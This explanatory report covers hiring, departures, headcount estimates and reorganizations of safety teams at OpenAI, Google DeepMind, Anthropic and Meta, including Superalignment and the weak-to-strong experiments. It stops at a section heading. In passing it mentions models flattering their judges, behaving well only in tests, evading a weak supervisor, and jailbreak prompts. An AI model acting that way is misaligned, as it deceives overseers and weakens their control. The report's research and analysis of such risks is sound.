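# Safety teams at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2025: hiring, departures and reorganizations

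## Safety work at AI companies before and just after ChatGPT

Safety staff at AI companies study how AI systems could do harm and try to make that harm less likely. Many of them work for frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Accounts of their recent history usually start on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next). Several of the safety teams, and most of the kinds of work they do, are older than ChatGPT.

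### What safety staff do and what they produce

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers intend. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described the problem to business readers as getting an AI system to do what people want. Alignment researchers mainly produce training methods, along with papers on where those methods fail.

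The most important method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, researchers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and they then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. OpenAI used this to turn GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute (computing capacity, mostly specialized chips) used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Alignment research could therefore be cheap and improve a product, which helps explain why a company would pay for it.

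Training on human feedback works only while people can judge a model's answers. Nobody can easily find every flaw in a large codebase, and a model may learn to tell its judges what they want to hear. Research on this problem is called scalable alignment, and at OpenAI it mostly meant training models to help people check other models' work. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries. Readers given these comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average, and the comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. Leike and his co-authors hoped eventually to hand most alignment research over to AI systems, but they admitted that even the least capable model able to help might be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned.

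Scalable alignment is part of what many researchers call AGI safety. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, described AGI safety as techniques for keeping a future system of that kind from causing a catastrophe. AGI safety overlaps with the safety of current models. Goldman noted that some of the most effective controls on today's chatbots, against racist language or instructions for bioweapons, came from people mainly concerned with future systems.

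Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up a language model, and no engineer decides what each one is for. The researchers try to work out which parts of the network carry which concepts or steps of reasoning. They produce tools and descriptions that customers would seldom notice. They hope developers will one day be able to see why a model gave an answer, and catch a model that behaves well in tests for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

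Dangerous-capability evaluation is closer to product testing. Staff give a model tasks such as helping to plan a biological attack, breaking into a computer system or copying itself to another machine, and they record how far it gets. The results are only as useful as the decision someone bases on them about whether to release the model, add protections or wait. In a related practice called red-teaming, people attack a model to see what they can make it do.

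Product safeguards are the protections around a system the public already uses. The staff who build them write acceptable-use rules, train filters that block harmful requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. This work grows with the number of users, unlike safety work such as interpretability.

Policy and readiness staff study what a company and the wider world would need to have in place before much more capable systems arrive. They produce advice, which a company's leaders are free to ignore. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for newcomers, separates the technical problem from governance, the question of which policies would reduce the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, later told Goldman that the plan that year was for companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and promise in advance how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous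 threshold. Legislators could then use those promises as a template.

### The companies in late 2022

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI employee Jacob Hilton loosely grouped the company's researchers in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, with about 100 working on capabilities (making models able to do more), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half the organization, which implies a total staff of about 290, roughly one in ten of whom worked on alignment.

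Some of those 30 people were making OpenAI's existing models behave better, and others worked on the problem of models that humans can't supervise. The early 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a figure of about seven people, but that covers only OpenAI's scalable alignment team. The essay also includes a guess that there were 300 alignment researchers worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities.

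Hilton's numbers are an insider's approximations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that many of the claims were no longer true of OpenAI, that he no longer held many of the opinions, and that the company's leaders tend to make misleading statements. The note does not mention the headcounts, which are still a reasonable baseline. Outsiders at the time had little to check them against. Larsen and Lifland wrote their survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), because they knew of no good source on who was doing what, and they expected to get some of it wrong.

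OpenAI also had a Governance team, which advised its leaders on avoiding existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster), and teams for Applied Safety, Trust and Safety, and Security. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had recently begun spending half his time on safety. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness, a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

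The gap in interpretability research at OpenAI dated from a split at the end of 2020, after which a group of staff left to found Anthropic. Chris Olah, who had led interpretability research at OpenAI, was one of the cofounders. Several members of his team stayed at OpenAI, but most of them moved to other work, and most interpretability research there stopped. This is the first case in this history of a line of safety research largely ending at a company because its leader had left, even though many of the people who could have continued it were still there.

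Hilton disputed the broader claim that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers left for Anthropic. Apart from interpretability, the main alignment group at the time of the split was the Reflection team, which had seven members. By August 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Hilton cautioned that this fact alone does not give a complete picture of the split, but OpenAI did enter the ChatGPT period with an alignment team that the split had not emptied. Interpretability was one of Anthropic's founding interests, and by the spring of 2022 DeepMind researchers were comparing their own interpretability plans with Anthropic's work.

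Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them into Google DeepMind in 2023. According to Google DeepMind, DeepMind began in 2010 and Brain in 2011, inside X, Google's division for experimental projects. Brain researchers invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large language models, in 2017, and Google put much of Brain's work into its products. DeepMind was better known for research such as AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go.

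DeepMind's safety researchers worked mainly in London, and two of their teams were recruiting in the spring of 2022. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once and asked how each new one would reduce existential risk. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer, larger projects on the strongest language models available. Its main idea was to have AI systems criticize themselves in a way human judges could follow. Like OpenAI's scalable alignment researchers, its members were trying to help people supervise systems they could no longer check on their own.

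Facebook, now Meta, formed its Responsible AI team after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI* (Facebook, 2021) describes the team as part of the company's AI organization and groups its work under privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency and accountability. The team had built Fairness Flow, a set of tools that engineers could use to look for statistical bias in a model, and had begun developing a method for assessing the impact of AI products. *Meta's progress and learnings in AI fairness and transparency* (Meta, 2023) reports on work in 2022, including new datasets for measuring bias in language models and a system that adjusts who sees housing advertisements, which Meta designed as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice.

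Meta's team worked on products that billions of people already used, and very little of its work concerned the control of future systems. Both its work and that of OpenAI's alignment team could be called "AI safety", though the jobs had almost nothing in common.

Meta had also closed a related team before ChatGPT appeared. Its Responsible Innovation team ran workshops with product groups to spot possible harms early. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reported its end in September 2022, a year after a company vice-president had praised it. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, the team had dozens of members, including engineers and ethicists, and Meta expected most of them to stay in other positions. A spokesperson argued that teams for specific issues would do better than one general team.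 This is similar to the argument for integration, which means placing safety staff inside research or product teams instead of in a separate safety team. The argument is hard to test from outside the company, because a specialist who moves to a product team may continue the same work or switch to something else.

xAI did not yet exist. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, after the race that ChatGPT set off had begun.

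### The race, the warnings and the promises

Hilton thought that OpenAI had already created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" before ChatGPT by releasing GPT-3 and a service through which other companies could use it. ChatGPT made the competition over language models more visible to the public. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, and investors put large sums into smaller companies. In July 2023, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) that Anthropic and another start-up, Inflection, had together raised more than $1.7 billion over the previous few months.

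OpenAI had worried in its Charter, the statement of principles meant to guide the company, that such a race would leave companies "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. When the race came, the companies had more money to hire safety staff and far more users to protect, but they also had to worry about a rival's next release.

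Warnings about AI reached a wide public in the same months, and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* linked them to the rise of ChatGPT and Bard. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organizers deliberately kept it short, and that their preamble explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

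The signatures drew as much notice as the statement. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were warning about systems their own companies were racing to build. Meta's leaders did not sign. Goldman later reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the prominent researchers who thought the talk of a threat to humanity was overblown and AGI was still decades away. This disagreement matters for staffing because a company whose leaders doubt the danger has little reason to hire people to study it, although the statement did not commit any signatory to hiring anyone.

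More specific promises followed on 21 July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, several of which concern the work of safety staff. The companies agreed to red-team major new models, internally and with outside experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the ability to control physical systems or self-replicate. They agreed to advance AI safety research, including on interpretability and robustness against misuse, and to publish reports on new models that include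 the results of safety evaluations. They also committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* added that the company would continue to invest in research on techniques for assessing dangerous capabilities.

Where these promises mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then released. Ee and O'Brien singled out this focus on the frontier as notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Associated Press pointed out, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. They also set no figure for staff or spending, so a company could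 keep its promise of "advancing" safety research with a team of any size.

OpenAI went further on its own that month and announced Superalignment, a team for finding ways to control AI more capable than humans. OpenAI's leaders had been telling employees since before ChatGPT that safety efforts would need to grow over time. The rest of this report examines whether the safety staff hired by OpenAI and its rivals in this period stayed, and whether their numbers grew as fast as the companies did.

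## How safety staff are counted

Frontier developers rarely publish how many people they employ to work on safety. Outsiders estimate the numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, the author lists of papers, and remarks by current and former employees. Hilton's figure of 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI in 2022 came from an employee's remark. Kokotajlo had already resigned from the company when he estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16.

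All of these methods miss people, and some add people who don't belong. Author lists do both. *Google Deepmind*, a page in a 2025 survey of the field, lists the company's safety publications, and the broadest of them, on its approach to AGI safety, has 30 authors. One is Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind who is the safety team's executive sponsor. Mary Phuong is not among the 30, although she was first author of another listed paper, about testing models for stealth. Author lists also miss most of the staff who apply existing safety research to Gemini, Google's main family of models, because people in that role seldom publish.

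### The narrow count and the broad count

Even with a complete staff directory, an outsider would have to decide which jobs are safety jobs. The narrow count covers staff who work full time on risks from highly capable future AI, in areas such as alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. The broad count adds staff who work on misuse, content rules, product safeguards and safety policy.

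The narrow count leaves out everyone who works on future risks only part of the time. It would omit Sutskever, who was spending half his time on safety in 2022, whereas a total in full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit that counts two half-time workers as one, would include him as 0.5. The narrow count also excludes an engineer who builds a filter against requests for help with bioweapons, although such weapons could cause catastrophic harm.

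The broad count includes that engineer, but it may not show a change in what a company's safety staff do. If ten alignment researchers leave and the company hires ten people to enforce its content rules, the broad count stays the same and the narrow count drops by ten. Neither count includes the security staff who protect models from theft.

Surveys of the companies define safety work differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the technical work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and defined safe AI development as building systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Arb Research's 2025 survey covered only technical work against large unintended effects of future systems, excluding misuse, policy and security. A researcher who studies how criminals might use a chatbot could fit the first definition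 but not the second.

The largest group of doubtful cases is the staff who train finished models to behave as intended, using reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods. This work was alignment research when OpenAI built InstructGPT, but it is now an ordinary step in making a product. Arb Research put the number of people doing it across the industry at more than 500 "in some sense". Counting them all as alignment staff gives a total several times larger than counting none of them.

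### A census of the field

The most detailed public attempt at a narrow count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. Its spreadsheet lists organizations working on technical AI safety, with the years they were founded and, where relevant, closed, and their estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). It covers 70 organizations and 629 FTEs. Without the three organizations that had closed, which accounted for 25 FTEs, 67 organizations and 604 FTEs were active in 2025.

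The spreadsheet lists 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's new superintelligence safety group. These 90 FTEs are about 15 per cent of the active total. xAI is not listed. A separate list of non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, has about 500 FTEs, including 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic.

An exponential curve fitted to the total FTEs of all organizations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21 per cent a year. The estimated growth in the number of organizations is 24 per cent a year.

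When readers asked where the staffing figures came from, the author said they were based on each organization's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their authors, and called the final number "an intuitive guess based on this information". An early version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and the author's total fell from 645 to 629 after a reader noticed.

A bigger problem for measuring growth is that the analysis has only one number per organization, the current one, and uses it for every year back to the founding. It therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, when DeepMind was a new start-up. The author agreed with one reader that this was probably too high, and with another that the total of about 50 FTEs for the whole field in 2015 was too high. An earlier version, from 2022, assumed that each organization began with one FTE and grew linearly.

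As a result, the 21 per cent annual growth reflects only the organizations that were founded, less the few that closed. A company could triple its safety team without affecting the curve. OpenAI has 15 FTEs in every year from 2016 onward, so the series shows neither the 30 alignment researchers Hilton reported in 2022 nor the departures of 2024. One reader compared the 21 per cent with a guess that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, and suggested that safety was falling behind. The 21 per cent is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. If most safety teams started small and grew, the method makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low.

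The estimates may also be too low. One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The author replied that the figures covered teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, that both companies had grown quickly, and that the figures might be underestimates. They may also leave out many employees who worked on safety some of the time.

Two readers checked the figures for organizations they knew. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group that the author had put at 10 FTEs, thought 18 was closer. Someone at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. These differences are large and run in opposite directions, so a gap of ten people between two companies in the spreadsheet means very little. The first researcher also thought the author was measuring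 how many people worked at AI safety organizations, and the author agreed. That approach works poorly for large companies, because most of their employees do something else.

### Company figures in the "Shallow review"

Since 2023 a group of researchers has also published an annual "Shallow review" of technical AI safety. They sort the field by line of research and try to estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on each. They say they spent about an hour per entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, using public information.

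In the 2023 edition of the *Shallow review*, the reviewers listed OpenAI's Superalignment team at "30?" and gave only a question mark for DeepMind's scalable alignment work and for Anthropic's main projects. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated 10 to 50 full-time equivalents for Anthropic's alignment groups and again gave a question mark for DeepMind's. It put the number for OpenAI's Safety Systems group, 80, in quotation marks and warned that this included many people working to prevent bad language and copyright violations. These figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 30 to 80 in a year, because the 80 is closer to a broad count and the 30 was a narrow one.

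| Company | Gavin, 2023 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "30?" (Superalignment) | "80" (Safety Systems) | 15 technical, 10 governance |
| Google DeepMind | ? | ? | 30 technical, 10 governance |
| Anthropic | ? | 10–50 | 40 technical |

By 2025 the reviewers had stopped estimating the companies' headcounts. Arb Research listed OpenAI's safety teams by name, along with some of the people at each major company. It counted 21 publications from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI, 6 from Meta and none from xAI. Publications are easier to check than staff numbers, but companies differ in what they choose to publish, and teams of the same size can produce different numbers of papers.

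A still higher figure for OpenAI appeared in 2026. In her newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, puts her estimate at about 373 people at four companies, around 200 of them at OpenAI. The summary does not define who counted as safety staff.

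Between late 2024 and early 2026, outsiders put OpenAI's safety staff at 80, then 15, then about 200. The company was hiring throughout, but hiring and departures can't plausibly explain those changes, so most of the variation must come from differences in whom each person counted.

### Where one team ends

Insiders also find safety staff hard to count. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI Alignment team covered interpretability and scalable oversight (helping people supervise capable systems), and its Frontier Safety team tested for dangerous capabilities. When a reader asked that year how large the teams were, their lead answered that it depended on where one drew the boundaries, and that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible.

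The lead's count was narrow. It excluded people working on present-day safety and on robustness, and the teams belonged to a larger safety organization that also included Gemini Safety, which trained the current models to behave safely. The work of Gemini Safety and the AGI teams overlapped. Several of the AGI teams' projects tested practical methods on existing models, and a researcher known for one of the methods AGI safety staff were studying could easily have worked in either group.

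The 2025 analysis used 30 for Google DeepMind, the bottom of the lead's range from a year earlier. A commenter on the post thought the team had "40+ people now". People close to the subject offered these numbers in good faith, but comparing 50 for 2024 with 30 for 2025 would show that DeepMind lost two-fifths of its safety researchers, while comparing 30 with 40 would show growth of a third.

Growth rates can be more reliable than totals, as long as one person applies the same boundary at both dates. The lead picked an arbitrary boundary to calculate the team's growth rate and expected other boundaries to give similar rates. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the expectation is reasonable if all parts of the team grow at about the same pace. The rates would differ if the company mostly hired people who count under some boundaries but not others, such as those who split their time between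 future risks and the current product.

### The safety share

A headcount alone does not show whether safety work has kept up with the rest of a company. For that, the usual measure is the safety share, which is safety staff divided by all staff:

safety share = S / N

The safety share of a company's staff is S / N, where S is the narrow or the broad count of safety staff and N is the company's total staff on the same date. Anyone quoting a share needs to state which count it uses. If S grows at a rate g and N at a rate h, the share is multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + h). It falls whenever g is smaller than h, even if the company is hiring safety staff quickly.

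A hypothetical company with 500 employees, 20 of whom work on safety, has a safety share of 4 per cent. If it has 2,000 employees and 40 safety staff two years later, its safety team has doubled, but its safety share has halved to 2 per cent because the whole company has quadrupled. It would have needed 80 safety staff to stay at 4 per cent. An executive citing the size of the team and a critic citing its share of the company could therefore give opposite accounts of the same change, and both would be telling the truth.

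Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the workforce matters more depends on the work they do. Forty interpretability researchers can probably learn more about a model than twenty, and the number of salespeople the company has hired makes little difference to their work. But if safety staff have to review every product launch or test every new model before release, their workload grows with the company's output, so a falling share is more worrying. For staff who watch for abuse, the number of users may be a better comparison than the number of employees.

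The safety share also depends heavily on the denominator. Hilton's figure of 30 alignment researchers was about a tenth of OpenAI's staff in 2022, but about 21 per cent of its researchers. Uncertainty in the safety headcount, S, makes the share uncertain in the same proportion. DeepMind's range for S is 30 to 50, so its highest defensible share is two-thirds larger than its lowest.

### When a reorganization changes the count

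A reorganization can lower the count of safety staff without changing anyone's work. Suppose a company has a safety department of 40, including 12 people who make models harder to trick. Managers move those 12 into the group that builds the company's chatbot, where they continue the same projects. An outsider who counts from the department's team page will find 28 safety staff and may report a 30 per cent cut. Managers can also raise the count by moving a content-moderation team into the safety department.

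Dissolving a named team causes the same problem. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, so a count by team would put it at zero from then on. The review published late that year counted by line of research, and it still listed 10 to 50 FTEs for automating alignment work, the team's main line of research. A reader objected that the leaders had left and that no new work towards the team's stated goal had appeared. A contributor replied that relevant work was continuing in another OpenAI group, Alignment Science. Arb Research wrote a year later that Superalignment had no named successor.

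## OpenAI's new safety teams in 2023

In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team had a scalable alignment group and a practical alignment group. The practical group worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The groups separated after ChatGPT became a large product, because improving it took far more work on human feedback than a research team could do. Scalable alignment became Superalignment, and practical alignment moved to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, according to Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023).

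### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who made it his core research focus. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and that they had no way of controlling it. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, and OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike told Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that nobody knew how much time there was and that he wanted an ambitious deadline the team might still meet.

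The team planned to align a superintelligence by first building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and using large amounts of compute to run it at scale. That system would work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one. The team needed a way to train the first system on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help evaluate its work. It also needed ways to check the result, such as automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. To test these checks, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the checks detected them.

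Leike expected to automate one kind of task after another. He thought the wider industry would automate ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, anyway. His team would focus on questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments might improve human oversight. He thought large gains would require automating nearly all tasks. With 99 or 99.9 per cent automated, research output could rise by a factor of 10, 100 or even 1,000, in his view.

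Filan raised a danger that Leike and his co-authors had already admitted in 2022, that an AI system able to help with alignment might itself be unsafe because it would have to be creative and good at planning. Leike answered that nobody could know in advance which skills would appear first, and that small, self-contained tasks would not require a system with long-term goals. Filan replied that even deciding what to do next requires a view of the whole problem. Leike proposed putting that context in the system's instructions and having people judge each suggestion. This depends on people being able to recognize a good research direction, but the team existed because human judgement was expected to become inadequate. Leike was more hopeful, since he thought checking an answer was usually easier than producing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money and attention but was "deeply, deeply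 skeptical" of the plan, and wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that he could not see how it made the hard parts easier.

OpenAI advertised for machine learning researchers and engineers, including people who had never worked on alignment, which it regarded as "fundamentally a machine learning problem". But many of the first members already worked at OpenAI. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and others came from elsewhere in the company.

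In late July 2023, Leike said the team had about 20 people. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI closed it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. The team probably had between 20 and 30 members for most of the time it existed.

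All 20 belong in the narrow count. That is almost three times the seven or so people working on scalable alignment in early 2023, though transfers account for some of the increase. Hilton reported 30 alignment researchers in 2022, but that figure included people working on current models, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean a cut.

Superalignment's two leaders ran the team together for less than five months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman, whom the company soon rehired. People familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever played no part in directing it after that.

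### Preparedness

Superalignment dealt with AI systems that might act against people's wishes. OpenAI created a second team, Preparedness, mainly to study what people might do with more capable models. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI builds new team to check AI risks* dates the announcement to 25 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI presented the team as part of its contribution to the summit.

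Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, his staff would test new frontier models and try to forecast catastrophic risks in four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. OpenAI gave no headcount. In December, Madry was still describing Preparedness as a new team he was building.

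He recruited partly through a contest. OpenAI asked the public for plausible but overlooked ways to misuse its models, offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits to use them, and said it would look for job candidates among the best entrants. Roughly 70 per cent of the hundreds of entries stressed persuasion. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis and tampering with patients' medicine doses.

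On 18 December OpenAI published the team's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Staff would rate the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI would not develop a model further if that risk was "critical", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Preparedness would report regularly to a new Safety Advisory Group, which would advise the company's managers and board. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) exaggerated the team's authority, since Preparedness would supply measurements for others to use in making decisions. The article itself says the board would have the power to overrule Altman.

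Most of Preparedness belongs in the narrow count, although Arb Research's narrower definition would exclude much of its work.

### Safety Systems and the policy staff

By December 2023 OpenAI had a third safety team, Safety Systems, for models already in use. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety* describes the team as building on the company's earlier practical alignment and applied safety work. Leike told Wiblin that safety work on current products included monitoring for abuse and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. He was glad OpenAI was doing this work, but it was not what Superalignment was for.

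Madry (2023) explained in *Preparedness @ OpenAI* how the three teams divided the field. Safety Systems tried to stop people from exploiting OpenAI's current systems, Superalignment worried about AI that was itself bad, and Preparedness studied how the harm that malicious people could do with AI would change over time. Preparedness's list also included models that copy themselves without permission, although this is closer to Superalignment's subject than to misuse.

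Safety Systems belongs only in the broad count of safety staff. Most of the hundred or more people who took over practical alignment also belong only there, if they count at all, since many were just making a better chatbot. If Leike's estimates were about right, far more people at OpenAI were doing this kind of work by mid-2023 than were preparing for superintelligence.

OpenAI's policy research group predated the new safety teams. Miles Brundage led the Policy Research team and later its successor, AGI Readiness, which OpenAI dissolved in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits these teams with starting the company's external red-teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, the reports that describe a model's risks and how the company tested it. They also published research on regulation and on the control of computing hardware.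 As senior adviser for AGI readiness, Brundage told executives and the board where he thought the company was unprepared.

The broad count includes safety policy, but a few of the policy staff are hard to classify. In July 2023, three months before OpenAI announced Preparedness, Leike said that the company's governance team was working on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Anyone doing that full time would belong in the narrow count. AGI Readiness also had an economic research group for much of its existence, and most of that group's work would fit neither count.

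### The weak-to-strong experiments

Superalignment's main published result came in December 2023. The team wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, but such models did not exist. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor, and tested whether a much larger model could learn from the small model's flawed answers and still outperform it.

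They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained the large model on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. They called their measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

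If the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that scores 70 per cent has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the small model that supervised it, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

A large student model can outperform its supervisor because it has usually already learned a good deal about the task from the text it was first trained on. The supervisor's labels then only have to show it which task to do. But the student may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

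The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in its initial training as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much earlier OpenAI model. The researchers then also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor, this raised the recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The change did not help everywhere, and it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

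Students did worse on chess puzzles, recovering almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less. Burns and colleagues got better results by using the small model to train a medium-sized one, which then labelled examples for the next. This was a small-scale version of Superalignment's long-term plan, in which each AI system would help align a more capable one. In early trials, however, the method helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the third task.

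The method worked worst on reward modelling, the preference-predicting step in training on human feedback and the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised the figure by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

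Even the good results may overstate how well the methods would work on future systems. The large models had never learned to imitate small models, whereas future systems will have read a great deal of human writing and may find human errors easy to copy. People could also answer the test questions, so GPT-4 had probably seen similar material before. A skill that no human has might be harder to draw out. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real systems.

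Kahn later overstated the paper's result, summarizing it as a weaker model successfully controlling a stronger one. The small model only supplied labels, and the researchers measured how accurate the large model became. They did not test whether a weak supervisor could control a model that was trying to evade it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by other researchers, uses mathematical analysis to trace the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warns against training the strong model on weak labels for too long. The OpenAI group had seen the same problem in 2023. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training examples.

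### Grants for outside researchers

In the same month, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme with weak-to-strong generalization first on its list of topics. It offered grants of between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research. OpenAI did not ask applicants for experience in alignment, just as it had not for its own vacancies.

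OpenAI ran the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how they split the cost. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, but gave no source.

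## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power

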